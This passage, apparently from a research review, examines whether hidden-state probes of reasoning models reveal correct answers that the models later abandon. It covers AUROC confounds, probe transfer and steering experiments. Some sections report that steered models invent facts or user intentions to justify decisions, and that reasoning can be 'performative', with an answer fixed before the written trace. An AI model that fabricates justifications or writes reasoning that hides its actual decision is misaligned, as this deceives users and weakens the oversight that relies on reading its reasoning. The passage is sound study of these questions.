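Memorised answers of this kind cannot explain all the losses. Even if Qwen3 had memorised every answer it gave without a reasoning trace and then lost all of them, they would account for only 25 of the 33.3 percentage points it lost on AIME 2025. For InternS1, the figure would be at most 11 of 33.3. Qwen3-4B came out in 2025, so it cannot have been trained on the AIME 2026 answers, yet *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* still found failed traces on those problems with early prefixes from which the model usually reached the correct answer.

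### The missing control

None of these studies compares the answers read from a trace with an equal number of guesses made without reasoning. If a researcher takes nine readings from a trace, the control is nine independent answers from the same model to the same question, given without reasoning. The researcher then counts how many of the questions the model finally got wrong had at least one right answer among the nine guesses, and how many had one among the nine readings. If the guesses hit as often as the readings, the readings are no evidence that reasoning had found the answer.

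The nearest published comparison is by Caldarella and colleagues, who plot oracle stopping beside pass@K, which counts a question as solved if any of several attempts is right. The comparison shows how much repeated attempts can raise a model's score, but it does not pair each trace with the same number of answers given without reasoning.

Ballon and colleagues may already have most of the data for such a control. To test whether the content of a trace matters, they replaced each prefix with an equal number of random tokens and still forced an answer. Accuracy with a full-length random replacement stayed within about 4 points of accuracy with no trace. Because they did this at every tenth of the trace, each question has nine readings taken without relevant reasoning. They report average accuracy, but the same readings could show how many questions received at least one right answer, which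 is the count needed here.

Independent guesses vary more than successive readings of one trace, so even when there are equally many of both, the guesses will cover more options and hit the right one more often. On a four-option question with 126 readings, the control would almost always include the right answer unless the model very strongly favored a wrong one. A trace that moved between only two options could contain real knowledge and still compare badly with the control. A fairer control would draw guesses until they had produced as many different answers as the trace did.

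Another test is whether right answers recur more often than wrong ones when the model rewrites the end of a solution. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* gives two examples from AIME 2025 in which the model rewrote the last quarter of a solution. The correct solution led to the same answer again, while the incorrect one led to a different wrong answer. A right answer reached by luck should be no more likely to recur than a wrong one. If abandoned right answers recur more often than abandoned wrong answers, chance would be a poor explanation for the right ones.

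## Whether hidden states register that an answer is correct

The unused-knowledge account is true only if a model's hidden states distinguish a right answer from the wrong one that replaces it. The main evidence for this account comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained probes to estimate whether the answer a model has just reached is correct.

### Probes for intermediate answers

Zhang and colleagues prepared their data and trained their probes in four steps:

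1. They split each trace into paragraphs and began a new segment wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively".
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, extracted the answer each segment reached and compared it with the key. Segments without an answer joined the closest segment that had one.
3. They saved the reasoning model's last-layer hidden state at the final token of each segment.
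4. They trained a small neural network to predict from this state whether the segment's answer was correct.

The experiments used QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, the AIME and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles). Each of the 24 combinations of model and dataset had its own probe. Sixteen of the selected probes had no hidden layer and just took a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.

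On new questions from the same dataset, the reported AUROCs are above 0.7 throughout and over 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the AIME. However, one table in the paper gives 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on KnowLogic, and the AIME result is less certain because it is based on 104 answers to 25 problems.

They also describe the probes as well calibrated, with an expected calibration error below 0.1. This error is the average gap between the probe's scores and how often answers with similar scores are correct. But three of the 24 values in their table exceed 0.1, and the highest is 0.14, for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the AIME.

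The next table shows how well the probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B worked on datasets other than their own. The values are AUROCs.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probe trained on MATH scored 0.84 on MATH and 0.63 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on the puzzles reached only 0.67, so most of the drop comes from correctness being harder to detect from hidden states on the puzzles. Transfer can fail even within mathematics. For QwQ-32B, a MATH probe scored 0.55 on GSM8K, close to chance.

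Calibration worsened more than ranking did. The calibration error of the Llama model's MATH probe rose from 0.03 on MATH to 0.28 on the AIME. The probe had learned from traces in which 77% of the answers were correct. The share is much smaller on the AIME, so the probe probably overestimated how likely those answers were to be correct. Even the probe trained on AIME problems was often wrong about this model's answers. Of the AIME 2025 answers it classed as correct, only 37% were.

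### Reading an answer before it is written

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a probe could predict if an answer would be correct before the model had written it. They took hidden states at the end of each paragraph within a segment and labeled each one by whether the answer at the segment's end was correct. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the segment, 69% halfway through and 74% just before the end, compared with a peak of 79%. They conclude that the hidden states carry "look-ahead" information.

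The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. The published precision and recall imply that about 70% of this model's MATH answers were correct, so a rule that labelled every answer correct would have matched the probe's accuracy at the halfway point. The AUROC, which such a rule cannot inflate, also rose towards the end of the segment.

A bigger problem is that most of these answers repeated earlier ones. The test traces contained about seven answers each, so roughly six in seven segments came after the model had already answered the question. Kang and colleagues found that reflections nearly always confirm the previous answer. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the answer already in the trace was correct. Testing only the first segment of each trace would avoid this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that result separately.

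They also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that does not write long reasoning traces. This probe was much worse at ranking MATH answers than the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and it was worse calibrated. They take this as a sign that training on long traces strengthens self-verification. However, the reasoning model has usually reached its final answer several times before giving it, and the hidden state may reflect this agreement, while the instruct model answers only once. Other work finds similar information in models without reasoning training. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) detects errors from the hidden states of nine models from three families, only some of them reasoning models. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues find that hidden states are already organised by reasoning step in base models, which have had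 no reasoning training.

### Stopping on the probe's score

To test whether models use this information, Zhang and colleagues replayed R1-Distill-Llama-8B's MATH traces and stopped each one at the first answer whose probe score passed a threshold. The full traces, with a limit of 10,000 tokens, gave the correct answer to 88.6% of problems.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 88.6% | none |
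| 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
| 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The 24% saving that Zhang and colleagues emphasise came with a drop in accuracy of 0.4 percentage points, or about two problems. At a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that stopped after a fixed number of answers and used a similar number of tokens.

Stopping did not raise accuracy at any of these thresholds. Stopping changes the result for a problem only if the answer at the exit and the final answer differ in correctness. At 0.9, the number of lost answers the rule rescued must have equaled the number of later corrections it prevented, and both may have been zero. This is a weak test of the unused-knowledge account, because there may have been few lost answers to rescue. At the loss rate of about 3% that Zhou and colleagues found on similar problems, the roughly 500 traces would contain only about 15.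 The result does show that the model often kept writing after an answer that a probe could identify as probably correct. Other exit rules face the same trade-off between rescued answers and prevented corrections.

### Recognising hard questions

The main objection to these AUROCs is that a probe can earn them by detecting only whether a question is easy.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how this works with an identity. Of the pairs of right and wrong answers that AUROC compares, let λ be the share in which both belong to the same question. Then

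pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions).

A score that depends only on the question gives all answers to the same question the same value, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. If a study uses one attempt per question and one reading per attempt, λ is zero, and even a high pooled AUROC doesn't compare two answers to the same question.

Zhang and colleagues took several answers from each trace, so their λ is above zero, but only slightly. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave 3,380 answers to 491 MATH problems, or about seven per trace. If every trace had seven answers, each would contain at most 12 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, for a total of about 6,000. There are about 2.4 million such pairs across all questions, so λ would be about 0.0025. A probe that ranked answers perfectly within each question would then have a pooled AUROC only about 0.001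 higher than one that ranked them at random within each question. Some traces contain many more than seven answers, which raises λ, but the published AUROC of 0.84 still depends almost entirely on comparisons between questions.

A problem's difficulty alone can predict whether an answer is correct as well as probes do. On 192,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, Bulut found that an estimate of each problem's difficulty, made without reading the trace being judged, had an AUROC of 0.873. He also reconstructed a published probe that predicts the outcome from the first few tokens. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 across all problems pooled together, but 0.496, about chance, among responses to the same problem. Another probe, fitted specifically to differences among responses to the same problem, showed only a small effect, concentrated in three problems that the model rarely failed.

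In a separate test on two small reasoning models, Bulut fixed the analysis in advance and evaluated it once on held-out problems. A baseline that used only the problem's difficulty, topic, simple features of its wording and the model's identity had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding features of the first 512 tokens, including hidden states, raised this to 0.85. The 95% interval for the increase runs from −0.05 to 0.17, so the test does not rule out a moderate effect. Bulut notes that the result may not hold where the model has just reached an intermediate answer, which is where Zhang and colleagues place their probe.

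The same objection applies to the exit experiment. A score that only detected whether a question was easy would stop early on easy questions and let the model continue on hard ones. Even if it carried no information about whether any particular answer was right, it could easily outperform a rule that stops every trace after the same number of answers.

### Two answers to the same question

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. Kirin (2026) does this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin sampled four answers to each of a set of synthetic logic problems, in which the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

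A probe can easily appear to predict an answer that it is actually reading from the text, as an early version of the experiment illustrates. Kirin cut the text just before the line marked as the final answer, but an audit later found that the model had stated the correct conclusion before that point in 56% of its responses. He then used only the first 48 tokens and excluded responses that already gave an answer. A probe on these tokens predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model had assigned to the tokens it wrote.

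Much of that advantage disappeared once the baseline included question difficulty. On 1,164 new questions, a baseline of token probabilities and simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it required, had an AUROC of 0.681. The hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.683. Adding them to the baseline raised its AUROC by 0.053 to 0.734, with an interval for the increase from −0.006 to 0.109.

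The probe still gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question (95% interval 64% to 83%), while the baseline did so in 52%. Differences in question difficulty cannot explain this. Kirin found a likely explanation in how quickly the model answered. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier than the right one 78% of the time. The probe ranked the answers correctly in 76% of pairs where the wrong answer came first and in 52% of the others. The probe may therefore have detected that the model was about to answer too soon rather than that its reasoning was wrong.

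The result is also narrow. On grade-school mathematics, the probe ranked the correct answer higher in 53% of pairs, and in 57% with a related version of the model. Both intervals include the 50% expected by chance. The pairs came from separate attempts, and the probe made its predictions before the model had reached an answer. Studying abandoned correct answers requires comparing two answers within one trace, after the model has reached each of them.

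### What hidden states add to the visible text

A correctness signal in the hidden states could be equally available from the text. In Kirin's experiment, a simple classifier that counted words and phrases in the same 48 tokens scored the correct answer higher in 75% of the 73 pairs, about as often as the probe did.

On longer traces, hidden states predict correctness slightly better than features of the text do. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using about 144,000 traces from each on hard mathematics problems. Their probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The difference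 is statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the minimum for crediting the hidden states. Adjusting the probe's score for five variables, including trace length and problem difficulty, lowered its AUROC to 0.73 and 0.72.

Measures of uncertainty provide another comparison. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, calculate three of them at every token:

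- the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens, measured by their entropy;
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose, which is largest when p is one half;
- how strongly that probability would respond to small changes in the model's parameters.

They calculate the same measures for the final answer, which gives six series per trace. They summarise each series by its averages near the start, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A simple classifier on the resulting 30 numbers predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct traces than in incorrect ones.

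These profiles require the model's token probabilities and, for the third measure, its parameters, but no probe on hidden states. The 0.807 comes from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which is not a reasoning model in the sense used here. On the same grade-school problems, the two reasoning models reached 0.786 and 0.727. Each model answered each question once, so by Bulut's identity these AUROCs compare only answers to different questions. A profile that fell steeply on easy questions and slowly on hard ones would produce such AUROCs.

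A related method, *TrAC* (2026), combines token uncertainty with a check on whether the model changes its answer when asked again after a finished trace. *TrAC* reports that this estimates uncertainty better than agreement among eight separate traces does. Such methods may be enough for anyone who only wants to know which answers to trust. The unused-knowledge account, however, is a claim about the model's internal state. To show that this state contains more than the model has already written, a probe needs to predict correctness better than the text does.

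### Finding the step where a trace goes wrong

Subhnil and colleagues also tested whether a probe can tell how a trace failed. They divided each wrong trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and, at about 60% of the steps, sampled 8 or 16 rollouts to estimate the chance of still reaching the right answer. If V(t) is that chance after step t, the best chance still ahead is

V*(t) = the largest value of V(s) for any step s from t to the end.

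A trace counts as unrecoverable from the first step at which V* is 0.1 or less. If V* is already that low before the trace begins, the trace is beyond the model's ability. If V* first falls that low partway through, the trace is lost at one step, for example when a sign error makes all the later algebra wrong. If V* stays above 0.1 to the end, the trace is a near miss, since another continuation could have succeeded.

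The probe, trained only on whether final answers were correct, often failed to flag wrong traces. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the traces lost at one step, 80% of those beyond the model's ability and 47% of the near misses. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 71%, 72% and 49%. The probe for the larger model was still well calibrated overall, which is possible because wrong traces were a minority.

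The high scores for traces lost at one step complicate the unused-knowledge account. After an early mistake, a model can reason consistently toward a wrong answer and finish in a state that the probe cannot distinguish from success. If the same happens when a model abandons a correct answer, the wrong answer that replaces it could score as high as the right one did. The two kinds of failure differ, though, because a trace can be recoverable at a step where the model has not reached the right answer and would not give it if interrupted.

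The pattern also depended on how the probe was trained. In the larger model, the first probe scored a trace lost at one step above a near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, which read the same hidden states but was trained on rollout success rates on wrong traces, did so only 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in several other ways, so the labels may not be the only reason for the gap. A single probe's scores are therefore a poor basis for saying what a model's hidden states "register".

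Probes were generally no better at finding the failing step than a rule that always chose a fixed fraction of the trace's length. The rule was a strong baseline because traces lost at one step typically became unrecoverable about 70% to 75% of the way through. For the smaller model, it came within two steps of the right place in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained directly on the location of the failing step averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of 10 runs. Averaging five such probes slightly beat the rule under one of the two training settings. For the larger model, the only probe tested reached at most 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

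Noise in the labels could hide a real signal, since eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of whether a trace is recoverable. In addition, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the traces. In the larger model, the first probe's score was lower at the failing step than at other steps in similar positions, which was the one sign that the states contain some relevant information.

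### How readings change along the trace

A probe can show a model moving away from a correct answer only if its readings are stable enough to compare at two points. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, applied probes at every token in seven reasoning models. Single-token readings changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 could be ordinary fluctuation. Pooling the hidden states of all tokens up to the current one gave much steadier readings, but it also retains traces of earlier text, which could blur a change of answer. Zhang and colleagues use a single token, but always at the end of a segment, where readings may be more comparable.

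Mathematical errors were difficult to predict even with pooling, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also used the shape of the whole series of readings, which raised the AUROC on unfamiliar categories of MATH problems by 0.063 on average. The most useful features measured volatility, such as how often the readings crossed their own average.

The researchers' predictions of mathematical errors were almost as good after 5% of the trace as after all of it. They suggest that instability appears almost immediately when a model is going to fail. Question difficulty would explain the result equally well, because the features used for prediction include readings taken over the question itself, which may already reflect how hard it is.

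Sun and colleagues describe a different pattern, in which correct and incorrect solutions follow similar paths through the hidden states at first and separate late. They predict the final answer's correctness partway through with an AUROC of up to 0.87. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, in *Tracing the Traces*, find that the amount and direction of change in the hidden states over a trace predict accuracy better than the model's output confidence does, often early in the trace. These findings could all be true if the hidden states reflect the difficulty of the question from the start and the success of the particular attempt only later. Comparing several attempts at the same question, at each point along the trace, would separate the effect of difficulty from that of the attempt's success.

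*ROM* (2026) controls for problem difficulty by comparing two parts of the same trace: the last 20 tokens before the reasoning became redundant and the first 20 after. In 61 responses by Qwen3-8B to MATH-500 problems, a probe could tell the two apart, and its score rose sharply at the boundary. The probe was still 84.6% accurate after the researchers removed what the wording could predict, while a classifier that used only the wording was 63.4% accurate. This is good evidence that hidden states change when a model has finished solving a problem. *ROM* concludes that the signal also distinguishes correct endings of solutions from incorrect ones, beyond what position and wording explain. That supports the idea that the states register correctness, but the experiment doesn't compare a right answer with the wrong one that later replaces it.

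### Traces that abandon the right answer

None of these studies reports how a probe's score at the right answer compares with its score at the wrong answer that replaces it in the same trace. This comparison bears most directly on lost answers. The two scores could form any of four patterns.

| Score at the abandoned right answer | Score at the wrong answer that replaces it | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
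| High | Low | The hidden states separate the two answers, and the model goes on to the worse one |
| High | High | The probe responds to a completed answer or an easy-looking question |
| Low | High | The hidden states favor the wrong answer, as they might after a check that misfires |
| Low | Low | The question is hard for the model, and the right answer may have been a guess |

Only the first pattern supports the unused-knowledge account. Pooled AUROCs cannot show how common that pattern is, because lost answers make up a small share of any dataset. If a probe is right about nearly every answer that a model keeps, being wrong about most of the answers the model abandons would hardly change the probe's AUROC.

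The comparison would also need to include gained answers, where the model replaces a wrong answer with a right one. Suppose a probe's score tends to rise as the trace goes on, as confidence did in the models that Ballon and colleagues studied. Later answers would then score higher whether or not they were right. The probe would appear to work on gained answers and fail on lost ones, although it had measured only position. A probe that registers correctness should score the right answer higher in both cases.

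Zhang and colleagues already had the labeled answers and probe scores that the comparison requires, but probably too few lost answers. Estimating how often the right answer scores higher, to within about 10 percentage points, would take around 100 lost answers, or more than 3,000 traces at a loss rate of 3%. Subhnil and colleagues built a collection many times larger, but it lacks labels for intermediate answers.

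The probe's labels matter too, because a probe trained to predict the final outcome may not show that a model has temporarily given up the right answer, even if its predictions are perfect. After Zhou and colleagues inserted false corrections, most forced answers were wrong, but rollouts ended with the right answer about as often as before. Scores from a perfect probe for the final outcome would therefore have barely changed, while scores from a probe for the currently available answer, like that of Zhang and colleagues, should have fallen sharply.

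### Why a readable signal may go unused

Even if probes scored the abandoned correct answers higher than the wrong answers that replaced them, the model might be unable to use that difference. A probe learns how to weight the numbers in the hidden state from thousands of answers labeled right or wrong. The model can use the same information only if its own parameters combine those numbers in a similar way and the result affects what it writes next.

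Zhang and colleagues place their probe at the last layer. In a standard transformer, the type of network behind these models, that layer's output at a token determines only the probabilities for the next token, and computation at later positions draws on the earlier layers. A correctness signal in the last layer can therefore affect the rest of the trace only through the choice of the next token, unless earlier layers also contain the same information.

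A model that continues after the probe gives its answer a high score may still be using the signal in part. For example, it might write shorter checks after answers that score 0.95 than after those that score 0.6. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the length of the remaining trace depends on the score. If it does, the model is using the information, or something related to it, but not enough to stop where a cutoff on the probe's score would stop it.

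Changing the hidden states is a more direct test, and the results so far conflict. Kirin tried pushing them along directions found by probes, branching from altered states, giving the model more loops on questions the probe marked as hard, and training a small added component. None of these improved the model's answers. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also reports four failed interventions and calls the error signal a "diagnostic readout, not a causal lever". In one, replacing hidden states in wrong traces with states from correct traces made the output incoherent, which reduced accuracy to zero. Such a disruption is weak evidence about whether the model normally uses the signal. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, report that steering hidden states towards the typical path of correct solutions can correct a model's reasoning.

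Successful steering would show that changing the hidden states can improve answers, but the change might work by adding something the model would not have computed on its own. To test whether the model relies on the signal, researchers could remove only the direction the probe uses, just after the model reaches an answer. If the model then abandoned correct answers more often, the signal had been helping the model keep them. If that rate stayed the same, the model was probably not relying on that direction, although it could still hold the same information elsewhere.

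## Answers readable from the model before it writes any reasoning

Some probes predict the answer a model will give, correct or not, and several do so from hidden states computed before the first word of reasoning. A perfect probe of this kind would never reveal an abandoned answer, because its prediction would always match the final answer. If the predicted answer is correct and the final answer is wrong, either the model abandoned a correct answer or the probe misread the model. If the probe predicts the wrong final answer and the trace reaches the correct one along the way, the model has returned to its initial answer, as the settled-answer account predicts.

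The questions the model gets wrong are the best test of that account, because a probe that only detected the correct answer would still succeed on all the questions the model gets right.

### Judgements with two possible answers

Cox and colleagues used four tasks with two possible answers each. The models had to decide whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a social action is acceptable, whether a statement about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a few premises. The five models had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and had not been trained to reason at length. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the hidden state x at the final colon.

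The probe is a difference of means. Cox and colleagues averaged the hidden states for training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

The score of a new question is the cosine of the angle between its hidden state and this direction:

score = (x · w) / (|x| |w|).

The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models and the models' average accuracy with and without written reasoning. The AUROCs are slightly inflated because Cox and colleagues report results from the layer that did best on the test questions.

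| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78% | 80% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 86% | 86% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.81–0.96 | 72% | 82% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 69% | 78% |

On anachronisms, the probes predicted wrong answers as well as right ones. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, was correct on 77.2% of these questions after reasoning. If the model's errors were split equally between "yes" and "no", a probe that detected only the correct answer would have had an AUROC of about 0.77. The actual AUROC was 0.997, so nearly all of the model's wrong answers were already readable at the colon.

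Cox and colleagues note that answers are harder to predict on tasks where reasoning helps more, but the relation is loose. Reasoning helped about as much on sports as on logical deduction, yet the sports answers were much easier to predict. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, going from 65.4% to 89.6%, and also had the highest AUROC, 0.878. Reasoning must have changed at least 24% of its answers, so the probe was probably not just detecting the answer the model would have given without reasoning. It may also have used features of the problem that predict the answer the model will reach by reasoning.

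Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and altered the reasoning. When they replaced it with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 model-task combinations. When they edited it to imply the opposite answer, the models switched in 52% to 78% of cases on anachronisms and 10% to 38% on social acceptability. On anachronisms, then, the models could usually find the right answer without any reasoning but often abandoned it when the edited reasoning implied the opposite. Even an answer that can be predicted before the reasoning with an AUROC near 1 can therefore depend on what the reasoning contains.

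### Steering towards the other answer

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of w to the hidden state at every token after the prompt. They steered towards the wrong answer on questions the model had answered correctly. This changed the answer more often than an equally large push in a random direction at right angles to w. The comparison is necessary because any large enough push can make a model guess, which changes about half of all answers to a two-option question.

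The steered models often wrote reasons for their new answers. One model correctly rejected a sports statement about Lionel Messi without steering, but under steering it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the statement. In another case, the model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that this was implausible. The unsteered trace about krill and herring has the same form.

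GPT-5-mini sorted the changed responses by whether their premises were true and whether the conclusion followed. In a sample of 200, it labeled 47 as valid reasoning from a false premise, 40 as true premises with a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 as having both faults. Responses with both faults were more than half of the sample, and they became more common with stronger steering. Many of the changes probably came from damaged reasoning rather than a clean switch of belief.

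The steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it could have directly influenced the choice of "yes" or "no" without changing any belief the model held before the trace. Stopping the steering before the answer would distinguish these explanations. In gpt-oss-20b, the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried, the AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect even there.

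### Decisions to call a tool

Reasoning models do show early signals of another kind of choice, whether to call an external tool such as a weather service. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two benchmarks: When2Call, which tests models on when to call a tool, and one built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Before the first token of reasoning, the probes predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

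The AUROC then fell to its lowest point about 5% of the way through the trace and returned to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty. The dip may also come from the method, because each probe reads a single token. Before the trace, that token is the same for every question, but 5% of the way through, it can be any word. Boppana and colleagues found that a linear probe on single tokens predicted DeepSeek-R1's final option only 32% of the time, compared with 88% for an attention probe that pools all tokens so far.

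The prediction made before the reasoning trace agreed with the prediction at its end in over 80% of cases, and the prediction at the end nearly always matched what the model did. When the two predictions differed, either the model had changed its decision or the early probe was wrong. Only the cases where the model changed its decision could include a correct decision that it abandoned.

Part of the early signal may come from the request itself. Some When2Call requests come with no tools, and a probe that detected this would predict the decision even if the model had not yet made one. In the BFCL benchmark, requests that need a tool come from different collections than requests that don't, so a difference in style could also help the probe.

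*Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that choose between acting and abstaining, and compares probes of their hidden states with a classifier that uses only text. The text classifier had an AUROC of 0.631. The probes reached 0.64 to 0.68 at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the trace, and 0.976 at its end. For this decision, the hidden states added almost nothing to the text until the model had nearly finished reasoning.

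Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models, with 100 examples for each direction. The table gives the share of decisions that changed under the strongest steering.

| Model | Benchmark | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

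A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. When steering did change a decision, the models again tended to justify the change. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two judge models compared the responses with and without steering. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the judges agreed on the type of change in 58 cases where steering had produced a tool call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call.

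With reasoning switched off, the same push changed only 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions. Switching it off should have made little difference if the trace only justified a decision already made. The trace may help turn a push into a decision, for example by producing reasons that the model then follows. The difference could also arise because the researchers applied the push at every token, and a response with a trace has more tokens.

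### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, an easy benchmark of corrected exam questions that mainly require recall, and on GPQA Diamond, a hard one. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the final answer using an attention probe, a forced answer, and a monitor, which is a second language model that reads only the text so far.

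On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final option well from the start, while the monitor's accuracy caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compare how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise over the trace. A difference near zero means the final answer becomes readable in the hidden states at about the same rate as in the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker in that model.

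The term "performative" describes reasoning in which the model continues to write as if undecided although its answer can already be read from the model. The size of this effect depends partly on the monitor, which returns "N/A" until the text leans towards an option. Its accuracy therefore starts low even on a question that any capable reader could answer at once. The gap between the answer readable from the model and the monitor's output shows that the model has not yet stated its answer, but not that the later reasoning could not have changed it.

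Even on easy questions, the probe gave one option a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last in only 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces (41%) and 124 of 514 gpt-oss-120b traces (24%). In DeepSeek-R1, these settled traces contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks per step as the others. If the probe is right, the model never abandoned a correct answer in a settled trace, because its preferred option never changed.

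The probe's top answer can still change after its confidence is high partway through a trace. On a question about Python, its top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence in that answer rose to 90% as DeepSeek-R1 went through the options. At step 38, the model identified the question as being about Python 3. The text and the probe's top answer then both changed to a different option, a change that Boppana and colleagues describe as a correction. Across many traces, they found that neither changes in the probe's reading nor changes of direction in the text consistently came first.

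The probe's early predictions on MMLU-Redux were much better for the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, than for its distilled versions. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A large model can therefore settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, even when a small model needs to reason to answer the same question.

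### A decision or the next word

A model about to write "47" must carry information about 47 in its hidden states, whatever final answer it gives. A probe applied partway through a reasoning trace may therefore be detecting the next candidate the model will write rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training two probes of the same design at the same tokens. One predicts M, the candidate the model is about to name, and the other predicts F, the model's final answer.

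They chose the token just before the model first names a wrong candidate, provided that it has not yet named the right one. They used only responses that ended correctly, so M and F always differ. With K candidates, their measure is

gap = [accuracy on M − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on F − 1/K].

The subtractions remove the accuracy that guessing could achieve. M is never the right answer, so a probe that learned only to rule out the right answer would still find M with probability 1/(K − 1). Where K varies between questions, these chance rates are averaged. A large positive gap means the hidden states reveal the next candidate much better than they reveal the final answer.

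The main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles in which no surface feature marks the right candidate. The experiments also used logical deduction problems from an existing benchmark. Each value below is a separate median over three training runs, so the gap may not exactly equal the difference between the columns.

| Model and task | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
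|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.511 |

The logical deduction row is weaker evidence because too few responses met the original condition and some of the tokens come after the model has written the right answer.

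The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. On DecisionDepth, the probe for Qwen3.5-4B found the answer 18% of the time sixteen tokens before its first mention in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the mention, the probe again found it 39% of the time.

A probe could also miss a final answer that the hidden states contain. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the hidden states. At a tenth of full strength, this signal raised the probe's accuracy on F to 32%, so the probe could detect signals of that kind. It could still have missed a weaker signal or one in a different form.

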